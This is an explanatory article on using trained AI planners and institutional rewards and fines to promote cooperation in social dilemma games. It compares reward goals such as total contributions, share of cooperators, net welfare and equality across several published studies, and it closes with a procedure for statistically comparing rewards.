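A designer who rewards the planner for total contributions can charge it for spending in the same unit, because the rules of the game set the value of a contributed token. The rules don't set a value in tokens for a cooperator, which the share reward would need. A member who raises their contribution from 0.49 to 0.51 adds one cooperator but only 0.012 tokens of group payoff, while a member who goes from 0.51 to 1 adds no cooperator and 0.29 tokens. Unless members give all or nothing, any value the designer assigns to a cooperator will be badly wrong for some of them.

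### A population that copies success

In *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* and *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Van An Nguyen, The Anh Han and colleagues study how much an institution should pay for cooperation if its goal is net welfare. Their basic model has N members who play the donation game in pairs. A cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains a larger amount, b, and a defector does nothing.

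If i members cooperate, a cooperator earns b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c on average and a defector earns bi/(N − 1). Cooperators are therefore behind by

d = c + b/(N − 1)

however many of them there are. The second term is there because cooperators can't receive their own gifts.

A member compares payoffs with another member chosen at random and adopts that member's strategy with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap)), where the gap is how much more the other member earns. The higher β is, the more strongly members respond to the gap. If a defector earns 0.6 more than a cooperator, the cooperator copies the defector 65% of the time when β is 1 and almost always when β is 10.

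Now an institution pays θ for every cooperator, who receives aθ of it. The i cooperators together create i × b, give up i × c, receive i × aθ and cost the institution i × θ, so

net welfare = i × [b − c − (1 − a)θ]

The bracketed term is the value of each cooperator. If a is below 1, this value shrinks as the payment θ grows, and it reaches zero when θ = (b − c)/(1 − a).

The frequency of cooperation goes the other way. With the payment, cooperators lead defectors by aθ − d, and the population is e^(β(aθ − d)) times as likely to gain a cooperator in the next step as to lose one. Left alone, it ends up all cooperating or all defecting, and stays there until a stray newcomer tries the other strategy. A takeover needs N − 1 steps in the same direction, so the chance that a lone cooperator takes over, divided by the chance that a lone defector does, is the single-step ratio multiplied by itself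 N − 1 times. If q is the long-run frequency of cooperation,

q / (1 − q) = e^(β(N − 1)(aθ − d))

This always rises with the payment. To get a frequency of at least ω, the institution has to pay

θ ≥ (1/a) × [d + ln(ω/(1 − ω)) / (β(N − 1))]

For a bare majority, the logarithm is zero, so the payment needed is d/a. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* prints this threshold with d instead of d/a. This appears to be a slip, because the paper's frequency formula leads to the version above and its theorem about the best payment uses d/a.

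### When each cooperator is a net loss

With 100 members and the payoffs from the 2025 paper's numerical examples, b = 1.2 and c = 0.6, d is about 0.612 and each unpaid cooperator is worth 0.6 to the group. The public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6 gives exactly the same two values if members give all or nothing and play in groups of four drawn at random from the 100, so everything below also applies to that game.

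At an efficiency of 0.5, the institution has to pay more than about 1.22 per cooperator before cooperation becomes more common than defection. But any payment above 1.2 makes each cooperator a net loss. At an efficiency of 0.8, the payment needed is only about 0.77, and each cooperator still yields about 0.45.

The table shows how frequency and worth move apart when members respond fairly weakly to payoffs (β = 0.1).

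| Payment per cooperator | Cooperation, a = 0.5 | Worth of each cooperator | Cooperation, a = 0.8 | Worth of each cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.60 | 0.2% | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.35 | 11% | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 25% | 0.10 | 87% | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 80% | −0.15 | 99.7% | 0.30 |
| 2.0 | 98% | −0.40 | over 99.9% | 0.20 |

Because every member here gives all or nothing, the total reward and the share reward agree, and the bottom row would score highest on both. At an efficiency of 0.5, the group would have been better off without a planner.

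To make cooperation as profitable as defection in a large population, the institution must make up the cooperator's cost c, which takes a payment of about c/a. A cooperator is then worth about b − c/a, which is positive only if a is greater than c/b. In the example, c/b is 0.5, and the exact threshold with 100 members is 0.505. A designer can estimate this threshold before training anything. If cooperating costs someone half of what it brings others, an incentive scheme that loses more than half its budget can't pay for itself by sustaining cooperation.

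A scheme above the line can still lose money if members hardly respond to payoffs. With β at 0.01, reaching 90% cooperation at an efficiency of 0.8 takes a payment of about 3.5, which is more than the break-even payment of 3.0.

Because of an error, the printed threshold gives a payment of about 0.66 for 90% cooperation at an efficiency of 0.5 and a β of 1. The correct payment is 1.27. With a payment of 0.66, long-run cooperation under the frequency formula would be less than one in a trillion.

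### Where the aims agree and where they part

Nguyen, Han and their co-workers compare three aims: more cooperation, lower spending and higher net welfare. How far these agree depends mainly on efficiency.

When incentives are worth more than they cost (a above 1), net welfare eventually grows without limit as the payment rises. A planner maximising either welfare or cooperation then has reason to pay more, and only the budget limits it. This result is better read as a limitation of the model than as advice, because no real incentive stays worth more than it costs however large the payment becomes.

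The 2025 paper finds that the three aims coincide at an efficiency of exactly 1 if members respond strongly enough to payoffs and the institution considers only payments large enough to sustain cooperation.

When the efficiency a is below 1, the best payment is either zero or close to d/a. In one example with 100 members, b = 2, c = 1 and an efficiency of 0.8, the best payment stayed at zero while members responded weakly to payoffs. Once their response passed a critical strength, the best payment jumped to near 1.28. An institution that cares about net welfare should therefore pay either roughly what it takes to make cooperation worthwhile or nothing, because smaller payments cost money and change little.

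Targeting a cooperation rate can push spending past this point. In the example with b = 1.2, an efficiency of 0.8 and a β of 0.1, long-run net welfare is highest at a payment of about 1.1, which brings 93% cooperation. Reaching 99% takes a payment of about 1.35 and lowers net welfare by about 8%. The review *Cooperation versus social welfare* (2025) argues that designers should aim for welfare first, because hidden costs often determine whether cooperation benefits the group.

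*Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* also reports simulations of 10,000 members on a square grid. Each plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours and then copies whichever neighbour scored highest. In one scheme, the institution pays a cooperator only if few enough of its neighbours cooperate. Among payments that kept more than 90% of members cooperating, total spending was lowest at about 2.6 per cooperator, but welfare was highest when the payment was about 3.0.

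This gap is less informative than it seems. By default, the simulations use an efficiency of 1, so extra spending is no loss to the group. An institution that minimises its budget will naturally spend less than one that treats its payments as transfers.

### Rewards or fines?

With fines, the institution spends θ on each defector, who loses âθ, where â is the efficiency of fining. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* proves a condition under which rewards do at least as well as fines when both change the payoff gap between cooperating and defecting by the same amount. With 100 members and equally efficient incentives, rewards do at least as well whenever the efficiency is at least about 0.09. If the efficiency of rewards is above about 0.54, they do at least as well however efficient the fines are. The paper uses a game in which cooperating brings others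 25 times what it costs the cooperator to show that fines can do better.

But this result depends on how the model adds up welfare. The sum includes only populations with at least one cooperator and one defector, and it ends when a newcomer's strategy takes over or dies out. If newcomers are rare, the population consists of all cooperators or all defectors nearly all the time, and the sum leaves out both of these states.

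At an efficiency of 1, the welfare given by the formula peaks and then falls as payments rise, even though payments cost nothing on balance and each extra cooperator adds b − c. This happens because the formula adds up welfare over the steps a mixed population lasts, and mixed populations last longest when cooperators and defectors get about the same payoff. With 100 members who respond very strongly to payoffs, the sum is about two-thirds higher at that balance point than at a clearly larger payment.

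The formula distorts the comparison with fines more, because it leaves out the fact that when everyone cooperates, the institution has to pay every member a reward but has nobody to fine. The table below uses the model's long-run frequencies, but it includes the uniform states and leaves out the short spells between them. Both incentives have an efficiency of 0.8, and b, c and β are as before.

| Spent per person rewarded or fined | Long-run cooperation | Net welfare per member, rewards | Net welfare per member, fines |
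|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.05 | −0.74 |
| 1.0 | 87% | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 1.5 | 99.7% | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 2.0 | over 99.9% | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Small fines are very expensive because most people keep defecting and the institution keeps fining them. Hardly anyone incurs a large fine, so large fines cost almost nothing. The paper's theorem implies that rewards should be better in every row.

This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of fines, because real groups always contain some people who defect by mistake or out of stubbornness. If 5% defected whatever the incentives, the advantage would be smaller, but fines of 1.5 would still leave 0.44 per member, compared with 0.29 for rewards of 1.5.

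### When members also reward and punish each other

People sometimes reward and punish each other directly instead of leaving incentives to an institution. In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 players on a grid, each of whom was a plain cooperator, a defector, a punisher or a rewarder. Punishers cooperate and give up some of their own payoff to reduce the payoffs of defectors they meet. Rewarders cooperate and give up some of theirs to increase the payoffs of cooperating partners. An institution could add 1 point to the payoffs of any cooperating type, or take 1 point from any type except plain cooperators.

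Paying plain cooperators did no better than having no institution. Paying punishers and rewarders together brought the most cooperation, and punishers accounted for most of the increase. Rewarders were better for welfare. Punishment lowers the payoffs of both the punisher and the defector, whereas a reward raises the total payoff if the recipient gains more than the rewarder gives up. A planner rewarded for the share of cooperators would therefore tend to subsidise punishers, while one rewarded for net welfare would tend to subsidise rewarders.

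The only fines that helped were those on defectors. Fining punishers nearly wiped out cooperation, because punishers cooperate and also limit defection.

The payment was too small to test whether paying ordinary cooperators works. In these games, a defector earns 5 against a cooperator, while a cooperator earns 3. The extra point raises the cooperator's earnings to 4, so defecting still earns more. The payment also gives ordinary cooperators an edge over punishers and rewarders, who bear extra costs. A fine on defectors doesn't have this side effect, because it helps all three cooperating types equally.

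The institution's choice also mattered only when members could change each other's payoffs by much more than they spent. When a punisher or rewarder spent 0.6 to change someone's payoff by 0.4 or 1, cooperation fell to almost nothing under every policy. When spending 0.6 changed a payoff by 3, the policies led to different levels of cooperation, but even the best of the fines kept less than a third of the initial level.

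### A trained planner that pays and fines

Each of these institutions uses a fixed payment or fine, and the researchers look for the best level by algebra or by trying many values. A trained planner can change its incentives as the group changes, which could make it considerably cheaper.

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Tobias Baumann, Thore Graepel and John Shawe-Taylor, 2018) describes an early example of such a planner. Two simple learning agents play a game in which each can cooperate or defect. Each agent has a single adjustable number that sets its chance of cooperating, initially 25%. After each round, the planner sees what both agents did and adds up to 3 points to each one's reward or subtracts up to 3. The planner aims to maximize the sum of the agents' rewards from the game itself, minus a small charge for the size of its changes.

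Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task, because a payment doesn't change the sum of the players' own rewards in the round when the planner makes it. It changes how the players learn, and the benefit comes later. The planner therefore looks one learning step ahead:

1. It works out how each player will adjust its chance of cooperating, given the game's rewards and the planner's current payments.
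2. It works out how those adjustments will change the sum of the players' rewards.
3. It changes its payments in the direction that makes this sum larger.

In symbols, the planner's parameters move in proportion to

Σᵢ (effect of the planner's parameters on player i's next step) × (effect of player i's step on the sum of rewards)

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points, mutual defection earns each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. This is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus a point for everyone. Whatever the other player does, a player who switches from defecting to cooperating loses 1 point and gives the other 3. The group gains 2, so the second factor is positive and the planner learns to reward cooperation. Once it gives a cooperator over 1 point more than a defector, the player's own learning shifts towards cooperation.

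The other two games were Chicken, in which defecting is the better choice only if the other player cooperates, and Stag Hunt, in which cooperating is the better choice only if the other player does too. The table gives averages over ten training runs. Each run had 4,000 rounds with the planner, followed by 4,000 with it switched off.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
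| Mutual cooperation, no planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Mutual cooperation, with planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Mutual cooperation, after switching off | 0.5% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Sum of rewards, no planner | 2.02 | 5.44 | 2.00 |
| Sum of rewards, with planner | 5.98 | 6.00 | 5.96 |
| Sum of rewards, after switching off | 2.60 | 5.73 | 5.99 |

In Chicken, the planner raised mutual cooperation by 95 percentage points but the sum of rewards by only 10%, because the players were already doing quite well with one cooperating and the other defecting. This sum rose by about 0.56 points per round, while the planner's incentives averaged 0.41. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the sum rose by almost 4 points per round with incentives of 0.77. A designer who looked only at cooperation would think the planner equally useful in both games.

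When the researchers switched the planner off, cooperation collapsed in the Prisoner's Dilemma and survived in Stag Hunt. In Stag Hunt, neither player gains by defecting from a partner who cooperates, so the planner only has to pay until both players cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players are tempted to defect again as soon as the incentives stop. Results in Chicken were in between and varied widely from run to run.

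A permanent incentive needn't mean permanent spending, however. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner rewarded cooperation until it became common, then relied on fines for defection. Its spending fell towards zero as defections became rare. Large fines cost little in the donation game for the same reason, once spending in the uniform states is counted. An institution with one fixed payment can't switch from rewards to fines in this way.

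The planner found this lower-spending policy even though the charge on its spending was tiny. Giving both players the maximum of 3 points would have reduced its own reward by less than 0.001 points, while establishing cooperation could raise it by almost 4. The charge was enough to discourage incentives that had no effect, but it didn't test whether the planner would withhold incentives that cost more than cooperation was worth. To test that, a designer would have to charge the planner the real cost of its incentives.

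In one of two variations that made the planner's task harder, it could only move points from one player to the other. Mutual cooperation stayed at 98.9% in Chicken but fell to 91.4% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 69.2% in Stag Hunt, where results varied greatly between runs. Moving points between players can't make mutual cooperation more attractive to both at once.

In the other variation, the planner had to estimate how its incentives would affect the players by observing play, instead of calculating the effect exactly. Mutual cooperation fell to 61.3% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52.2% in Chicken, but held at 96.0% in Stag Hunt. The planner also spent four to eleven times as much. This variation is closer to what a designer would face with people, because the designer wouldn't know their learning rules.

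### What changed in a harder game

In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) kept the look-ahead rule but replaced the one-choice games with the Coin Game. Two agents move around a three-by-three grid and collect red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. If both collect every coin they can, each averages zero. Both the agents and the planner now used neural networks, and the planner could add or take away at most 1 point.

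In five training runs of 250,000 episodes each, the agents cooperated somewhat more than they would by grabbing every coin, but the amount varied a lot and no run reached full cooperation. Learning took more than 100,000 episodes, even though the planner still had exact access to the agents' expected earnings. Baumann calls the training process brittle. Other later planners avoid payments by dividing a shared resource or changing who interacts with whom.

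Some runs also ended with one agent earning much more than the other, and in one of them an agent earned far less than zero, the reward it could have expected if both had taken every coin they could. Baumann suggests that the planner may have been rewarding or punishing agents for picking up coins of any colour, so that one collected more. Charging the planner for its incentives wouldn't have prevented this, because net welfare adds the agents' rewards together, so one agent's gain can offset the other's loss.

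## What planners rewarded for group wealth have learned

Three later planners work without payments. One recommends links between people, and the other two divide a common resource. Their designers trained them to increase the group's wealth but judged them largely by whether people cooperated.

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) rewarded their planner for a combination of the players' capital and the quality of its recommendations. Koster and colleagues rewarded theirs for the total players kept in the common-pool game described earlier. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Qin, Zou and Wang rewarded theirs for the average resources of a simulated population.

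| Planner | Reward | Test group | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends links (2023) | Capital and quality of recommendations | 16 people | 15 rounds |
| Divides one pool (2025) | Sum of what players keep | 4 people | 40 rounds |
| Divides many overlapping pools (2026) | Average resources | 50 simulated members | 200 rounds |

None of the three studies trained a second planner that was rewarded for the share of cooperators, so they show how much cooperation a reward for wealth can produce, but not whether a reward for the share of cooperators would have produced more.

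### What a link adds to group wealth

McKee and colleagues used a game in which 16 people are connected in a network. In each round, every player either cooperates with all their neighbours or defects against all of them. Cooperating costs the player 0.05 per neighbour and gives each neighbour 0.1. The planner receives the network and the latest choices, then recommends links for players to make or break, and they can refuse.

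Each of a cooperator's links therefore adds 0.05 to the group's capital in every round, whoever is at the other end:

gain in group capital = 0.05 × (number of links each cooperator has, added up over all cooperators)

In this game, each neighbour receives twice what the cooperator pays, so the group's net gain always equals total contributions. The share of cooperators does not always rise and fall with them.

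| Cooperators | Links per cooperator | Share of cooperators | Group gains per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 16 | 4 | 75% | 2.4 |
| 12 of 16 | 10 | 75% | 6.0 |
| 5 of 16 | 15 | 31% | 3.75 |
| 16 of 16 | 15 | 100% | 12.0 |

When 12 cooperators go from four links each to ten, the group's gain rises from 2.4 to 6.0, while the share of cooperators stays at 75%. Five cooperators linked to everyone also earn the group more than 12 cooperators with four links each.

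A planner can thus make the group richer by giving cooperators more links, without changing anyone's behaviour. Under a share reward, those links count only if they affect what people choose later.

How much a link adds to group capital also depends on which players it connects. A link between two cooperators adds 0.10 per round, and a link between two defectors adds nothing. A mixed link, between a cooperator and a defector, adds 0.05, because the cooperator loses 0.05 and the defector gains 0.10. The trained planner was more selective about mixed links than a planner that counted only capital and looked only one round ahead, which would recommend every one it could.

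### A planner that is lenient with defectors

McKee and colleagues trained the planner on simulated players fitted to the choices of people in the comparison groups. Each simulated player's chance of cooperating depended on its number of neighbours and on the number and proportion of them that cooperated. Thirty training runs from different random starting points produced similar policies, and the researchers tested one of the best with people. The similarity between runs makes their result less likely to be a fluke of training than Kulkarni and Brunswicker's, which rests on one reported planner per reward.

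Across all conditions, groups started with an average of 69.5% cooperation. By the last round they had moved apart:

| Condition | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 57.0% |
| Rule-based clustering | 11 | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 13 | 77.7% |

Only the trained planner raised cooperation over the course of the game. Its groups also had more capital than the other groups and very little inequality.

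The clustering rule separates defectors from cooperators and links cooperators to each other. McKee and colleagues based it on work by Shirado and Christakis, whose tie-cutting bots had raised cooperation. Cooperation declined under the rule in McKee and colleagues' set-up, so it may work better in others.

The trained planner almost always recommended linking two unconnected cooperators, and always recommended breaking a link between two defectors. It was less predictable with mixed pairs of one cooperator and one defector, recommending 58% of the possible new links and the removal of 50% of the existing ones. Timing explains much of this variation. The average defector received 1.4 recommendations per round to connect with a cooperator in the first four rounds, but 0.9 in the last four, when the planner also recommended cutting more of the existing mixed links.

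By the end, cooperators had about six more links than defectors. A typical defector had only a few neighbours, but nearly all of them cooperated. McKee and colleagues call this approach conciliatory, because it keeps defectors in contact with cooperators instead of isolating them.

Under this planner, the average defector also never earned less than the average cooperator, so money alone can't explain why people cooperated more. McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness and a tendency to conform probably contributed.

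Giving cooperators most of the links also fits the planner's reward, since only their links add to group capital. A planner trained on the share of cooperators might have learned the same arrangement if the arrangement made people more cooperative, but it would not have been rewarded for adding links that changed nobody's behaviour. The results do not show what a planner rewarded for capital alone would learn, because this planner's reward also included the quality of the recommendations.

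### What happened when a planner maximised links

The trained planner's groups had unusually many links, and several ended up with everyone connected to everyone. McKee and colleagues therefore ran three follow-up studies to find out whether the links alone explained the cooperation:

- **Lenient rule.** This planner copied the trained planner's pattern with a simple table of probabilities. For example, it recommended cutting a mixed link 4.8% of the time in the first round and 72.2% of the time in the last. It raised cooperation about as much as the trained planner did.
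- **Same number of links.** This planner aimed for as many links as the trained planner had produced, but ignored whether people cooperated. Cooperation fell.
- **As many links as possible.** This planner produced even more links than the trained one, and cooperation fell about twice as steeply as in the fixed networks (a coefficient of −0.51 against −0.24).

One likely reason for the collapse is that cooperation costs more with each added link. A cooperator with four links pays 0.20 per round, while one with 15 pays 0.75 and can save all of it by defecting.

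A reward for wealth over the whole game can reflect losses from a later fall in cooperation, but a reward for the number of links or for the next round's wealth can't. If 11 of 16 people cooperate and everyone is linked to everyone else, the group gains 8.25 in that round, so maximising links would seem an excellent policy for a planner that looks only at the next round. But if only three people are still cooperating later, the gain is 2.25, less than that of 12 cooperators with four links each.

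### Dividing one pool among four people

Koster and colleagues' planner gets the same reward for the same total earnings, however many people take part. Four players who return just enough to maintain a full pool of 200 units keep 57 units between them, and a single player who receives all 200 units can also keep 57. The share of the original members who cooperate is 100% in the first case and 25% in the second. If the planner learned to keep more people in the game, it must be because of how players respond to its offers.

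Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate people from 537 earlier games, trained the planner on these virtual players, and then tested it with 40 groups of real players. They compared it with three fixed rules, each tested with 40 groups: an equal split, a split in proportion to what each player had last returned, and a mixture of the two.

The planner's groups kept about 150% more than those under the proportional rule, the best of the three. Inequality was also lower, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4. The equal split had a coefficient of about 0.1, mainly because its pools collapsed and nobody earned much.

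The planner adjusted its offers to the state of the pool. When the pool was low, it was harsher on free riders and favoured people who were likely to replenish the pool. When the pool was full, the planner divided it more equally. It also tended to make excluded players a generous offer when it readmitted them. Its offers were more closely related to what players returned next than to what they had returned before, which suggests that it used generosity to draw people back into contributing.

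Equality was a by-product of rewarding the planner for group wealth. Among its games that lasted to the end, those with higher earnings also tended to be more equal (the correlation between earnings and the Gini coefficient was −0.5).

### A simpler rule that players liked better

Koster and colleagues then wrote a rule that imitates the planner's most important habit. With R for the units in the pool, the rule gives

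w = (R / 200)²²

as the weight on an equal split, and 1 − w as the weight on a split in proportion to the last round's returns. The exponent is so high that the rule is close to proportional unless the pool is almost full. A player who returned nothing in the last round would receive these offers:

| Units in the pool | Weight on the equal split | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
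| 200 | 100% | 50 |
| 190 | 32% | 15 |
| 180 | 10% | 4 |
| 100 | almost 0% | 0 |

A free rider therefore gets nothing useful until the others have rebuilt the pool, and then gets enough to contribute again. In simulations, rules that let people back in earlier did worse because they offered returning players too little to take part properly.

In a second experiment, with 40 groups per condition, the simple rule and the trained planner both outperformed the proportional rule. Group earnings didn't differ significantly between these two, but they were more equal under the simple rule. Koster and colleagues then retrained the planner on a much larger set of human games and compared it with the simple rule in 80 groups each. This time groups earned more under the planner (p < 0.05), but earnings were again more equal under the simple rule.

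Players rated the simple rule higher than the retrained planner, even though they earned less with it. They found it fairer and easier to understand, thought it encouraged cooperation more, and were more eager to play with it again. So the retrained planner would rank above the simple rule if the reward were earnings, but below it if the reward were the players' approval.

However, the instructions explained how the simple rule worked but described the trained planner only as aiming for everyone to make as much money as possible, so some of the difference in ratings may come from the explanation. Each group also rated only the mechanism it had just played under, so nobody compared the two directly.

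The retrained planner's advantage over the proportional rule also held for experienced players. In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row. Their earnings rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under the proportional rule.

### Wealth as a stand-in for cooperation

Qin, Zou and Wang studied the problem in networks of 50 simulated members. Each member is at the centre of a pool that it shares with its neighbours, so the pools overlap. A cooperator divides its contribution equally among all the pools it belongs to. Each pool then grows by 50%, up to a cap, and the planner decides how to divide it among its members. Afterwards, members tend to copy neighbours who earned more, as in the models of institutional payments.

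Under the proportional rule, cooperation settled at around 50%, and the Gini coefficient reached about 0.65. With the trained planner, on networks with a few highly connected members, cooperation came close to 100% and the Gini coefficient was about 0.3.

That remaining inequality is close to what the network itself produces. Well-connected members belong to more pools, so they end up richer even if everyone cooperates and every pool is split equally. For that case, Qin, Zou and Wang calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.31 and found 0.28 in simulation.

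The planner's reward included neither cooperation nor equality. But the rules of the game tie wealth closely to cooperation through the cap on each pool, which is 50 times the number of cooperators in the pool, multiplied by the proportion of its members who cooperate. For a pool of five members, the cap works out as follows:

| Cooperators in the pool | Most the pool can hold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
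| 2 | 40 |
| 3 | 90 |
| 4 | 160 |
| 5 | 250 |

A single defector lowers the cap from 250 to 160. A planner can make the population as rich as possible only if nearly everyone cooperates, so it isn't surprising that a planner trained on wealth learned to bring this about. In Koster and colleagues' game, however, one contributor can keep the pool full, so wealth is a much weaker indicator of how many people cooperate.

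Equality doesn't follow from the rules in the same way. Qin, Zou and Wang point out that high average resources can coexist with substantial inequality, so the reward doesn't guarantee the low Gini coefficient found with this planner.

### Wrong goals and goals that are hard to learn

Qin, Zou and Wang's planner couldn't learn from its reward alone, so they used three simple rules as teachers: the equal split, the proportional split, and a version of Koster and colleagues' rule that shifts between the two. The teachers controlled some of the training games. In some versions of the training, the researchers also penalized the planner for departing from the teachers' choices. They trained eight planners in each of four settings and counted a run as successful if cooperation exceeded 90%.

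| Help during training | Successful runs | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 8 | 5% |
| All three teachers, no imitation | 0 of 8 | 24% |
| Equal and proportional teachers, with imitation | 0 of 8 | 61% |
| All three teachers, with imitation | 7 of 8 | 94% |

The pressure in the training objective to imitate the teachers fell gradually to zero over the first half of training and stayed there for the second half. The teachers seem to have helped mainly by getting the planner past the early stage.

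That stage is so difficult because members can run out of units early in the game. They start with 20 units and use some up in every round. A member with four neighbours needs at least 5 units to cooperate. If it receives nothing from any pool, it has about 2 units left after four rounds and can no longer contribute. An untrained planner that divides the pools badly can therefore ruin the population within a few rounds. For most of the remaining rounds, the planner's reward is close to zero whatever it does, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

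All four settings used the same reward, so the failures show that training didn't find the policies that achieve group wealth, not that wealth was the wrong goal. The planner that maximised links, by contrast, achieved the goal its designers set, and cooperation collapsed, so better training would only have helped it produce more links.

A designer can often tell these two problems apart by calculating the reward for a policy with good results, even one written by hand. If that policy scores higher than the trained planner, the reward already favours it and training has failed to find it. If it scores lower, the designer needs to change the reward.

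The distinction also matters when comparing the total reward with the share reward. A share reward would probably have been just as hard to learn from in this game, because members who are too poor to contribute can't become cooperators. Without the teachers, both planners might have achieved almost no cooperation, with no significant difference between them. That result would not have shown that the choice of reward makes no difference.

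Even the successful planner started well but then declined on two of the four types of new random network in games lasting 20,000 rounds. A simpler rule that Qin, Zou and Wang derived from its behaviour continued to do well on all four. In some conditions, this rule lets members with few neighbours keep more of the pool centred on them. It divides pools centred on members with a moderate number of neighbours mostly by contribution, and divides rich pools centred on the best-connected members more equally.

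In all three studies, researchers turned what the planner had learned into a rule that people can read, and that rule did about as well as the planner or better in at least one test. A trained planner may therefore be more useful to a designer as a source of ideas than as the decision-maker.

### Planners with other goals

A few earlier projects varied the planner's goal or let the people affected have a say in it. None compared total contributions with the share of cooperators, but they show how a planner's goal can affect what it does.

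Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi (2021) built a central planner for the best-shot public goods game on a network. In this game, a member benefits if they or any of their neighbours contribute, and further contributions in the neighbourhood add nothing. Unlike earlier methods, which could optimise only for social welfare, this planner could also optimise for other goals. The survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) reports that Darvariu and colleagues considered both welfare and fairness.

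The best-shot game is a case where both contribution rewards are higher for the outcome with lower welfare. Suppose nine people are each linked only to the same tenth person. The game has two stable outcomes: either the tenth person contributes alone, or the other nine all contribute and the tenth doesn't. Everyone benefits in both, but the second takes nine contributions instead of one. It would therefore score higher on total contributions (9 against 1) and on the share of cooperators (90% against 10%), but lower on welfare. A designer who cared about fairness might still not want one person to be the only contributor.

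*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI Economist, the tax-setting planner mentioned earlier. Simulated people gathered materials, traded them and built houses, and each received an equal share of the tax revenue. The planner's reward was productivity, the sum of everyone's income before tax, multiplied by a measure of equality that falls as the Gini coefficient rises.

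Multiplying income by equality lets the planner give up some income for more equality. For example, an economy with an income of 100 and an equality score of 0.5 gets 50 points, while one with an income of 80 and a score of 0.7 gets 56. A planner rewarded for income alone would choose the first.

The planner learned to set tax rates above 50% at every income level, and as high as 80% for people on lower incomes. Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that voters would accept these rates. The reward included equality, but that gave the planner no incentive to choose a tax schedule people would support.

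### Letting the players vote

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, made public support the planner's goal. Four people played a public goods game with the usual multiplier of 1.6, but the planner decided how to divide the pool. Each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same smaller amount, except in the equal version, where all four received 10. After playing ten rounds under each of two ways of dividing the pool, the players voted on which to use for a final, paid set of rounds.

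Training needed far more votes than people could provide, so the planner learned from simulated players that imitated human contributions. These players voted according to their payout relative to their endowment, which pilot games had shown to be the best predictor of a person's vote. An extra coin therefore had five times as much effect on the vote of a player endowed with 2 coins per round as on the vote of a player endowed with 10.

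In the tests with people, the planner won a majority overall against each alternative:

| Alternative | Votes for the planner |
|---|---|
| Equal split | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction of endowment contributed | 54.5% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

The third alternative was the strongest competitor. When the richest player had 10 coins and the others had 2 each, the planner won 47.4% of the vote against it, which wasn't reliably different from a tie. The human referees had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won.

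The planner paid players largely according to the fraction of their endowment they contributed, so a poor player who gave 2 coins out of 2 did well. It returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half. The planner had in effect learned a threshold for cooperation that wasn't in its reward, so the designers didn't have to choose one in advance.

Koster and colleagues trained a second planner to win votes, but with simulated players that learned to maximise their own earnings instead of imitating people. When endowments were unequal, this planner paid mainly the three poorer players. With real people, the richest player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less, including the players the planner favoured. In a direct comparison, 57.2% of people preferred the planner trained on imitations of people. Both planners had the same goal, so the second did worse because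 it was trained with a poor model of how people would respond.

A vote also leaves the designer with choices to make about the goal. Tacchetti and colleagues note that researchers have to decide whose preferences to collect and how to combine them, and that a simple majority rule can override a minority with legitimate objections. For example, in a group with one rich player and three poorer ones, the three can outvote the rich player every time.

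## Testing a planner before relying on its reward

A designer who has trained planners on total contributions and on the share of cooperators still has to find out which reward works better and whether either serves its purpose. That requires more than one planner per reward, which is all that Kulkarni and Brunswicker report, and more measures than the two used as rewards.

### A procedure for comparing rewards

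1. Keep the members, the lever, the amount of training and the algorithm's settings the same for every reward, and rescale the rewards to similar sizes.
2. Train several planners on each reward, each from a different random starting point.
3. Have every planner play the same large set of test games, and calculate its average total, share of cooperators, net welfare and inequality.
4. Compare these averages, counting each training run as one observation.

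The fourth step matters because luck enters twice, once in training and once in the test games. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 15 tokens from game to game and 1 token from training run to training run. If one planner plays 10,000 games, the standard error of its average, as an estimate of what its reward typically produces, is

√(1² + 15²/10,000) ≈ 1.01

If ten planners play 1,000 games each, it is

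√(1²/10 + 15²/10,000) ≈ 0.35

The number of games is the same, but the second estimate is almost three times as precise.

A simple significance test shuffles the labels "total" and "share" among the training runs and counts how often the gap between the two groups is at least as large as the real one. With three runs per reward there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't fall below 0.10, even if every run on one reward beats every run on the other. With four runs per reward the minimum is 0.03, and with five it is 0.008. A designer needs about 17 runs per reward to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the standard deviation between runs, and about 64 for a gap half that size.

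The results can go into a table like this one:

| | Total | Share | Net welfare | Inequality | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | | | | | – |
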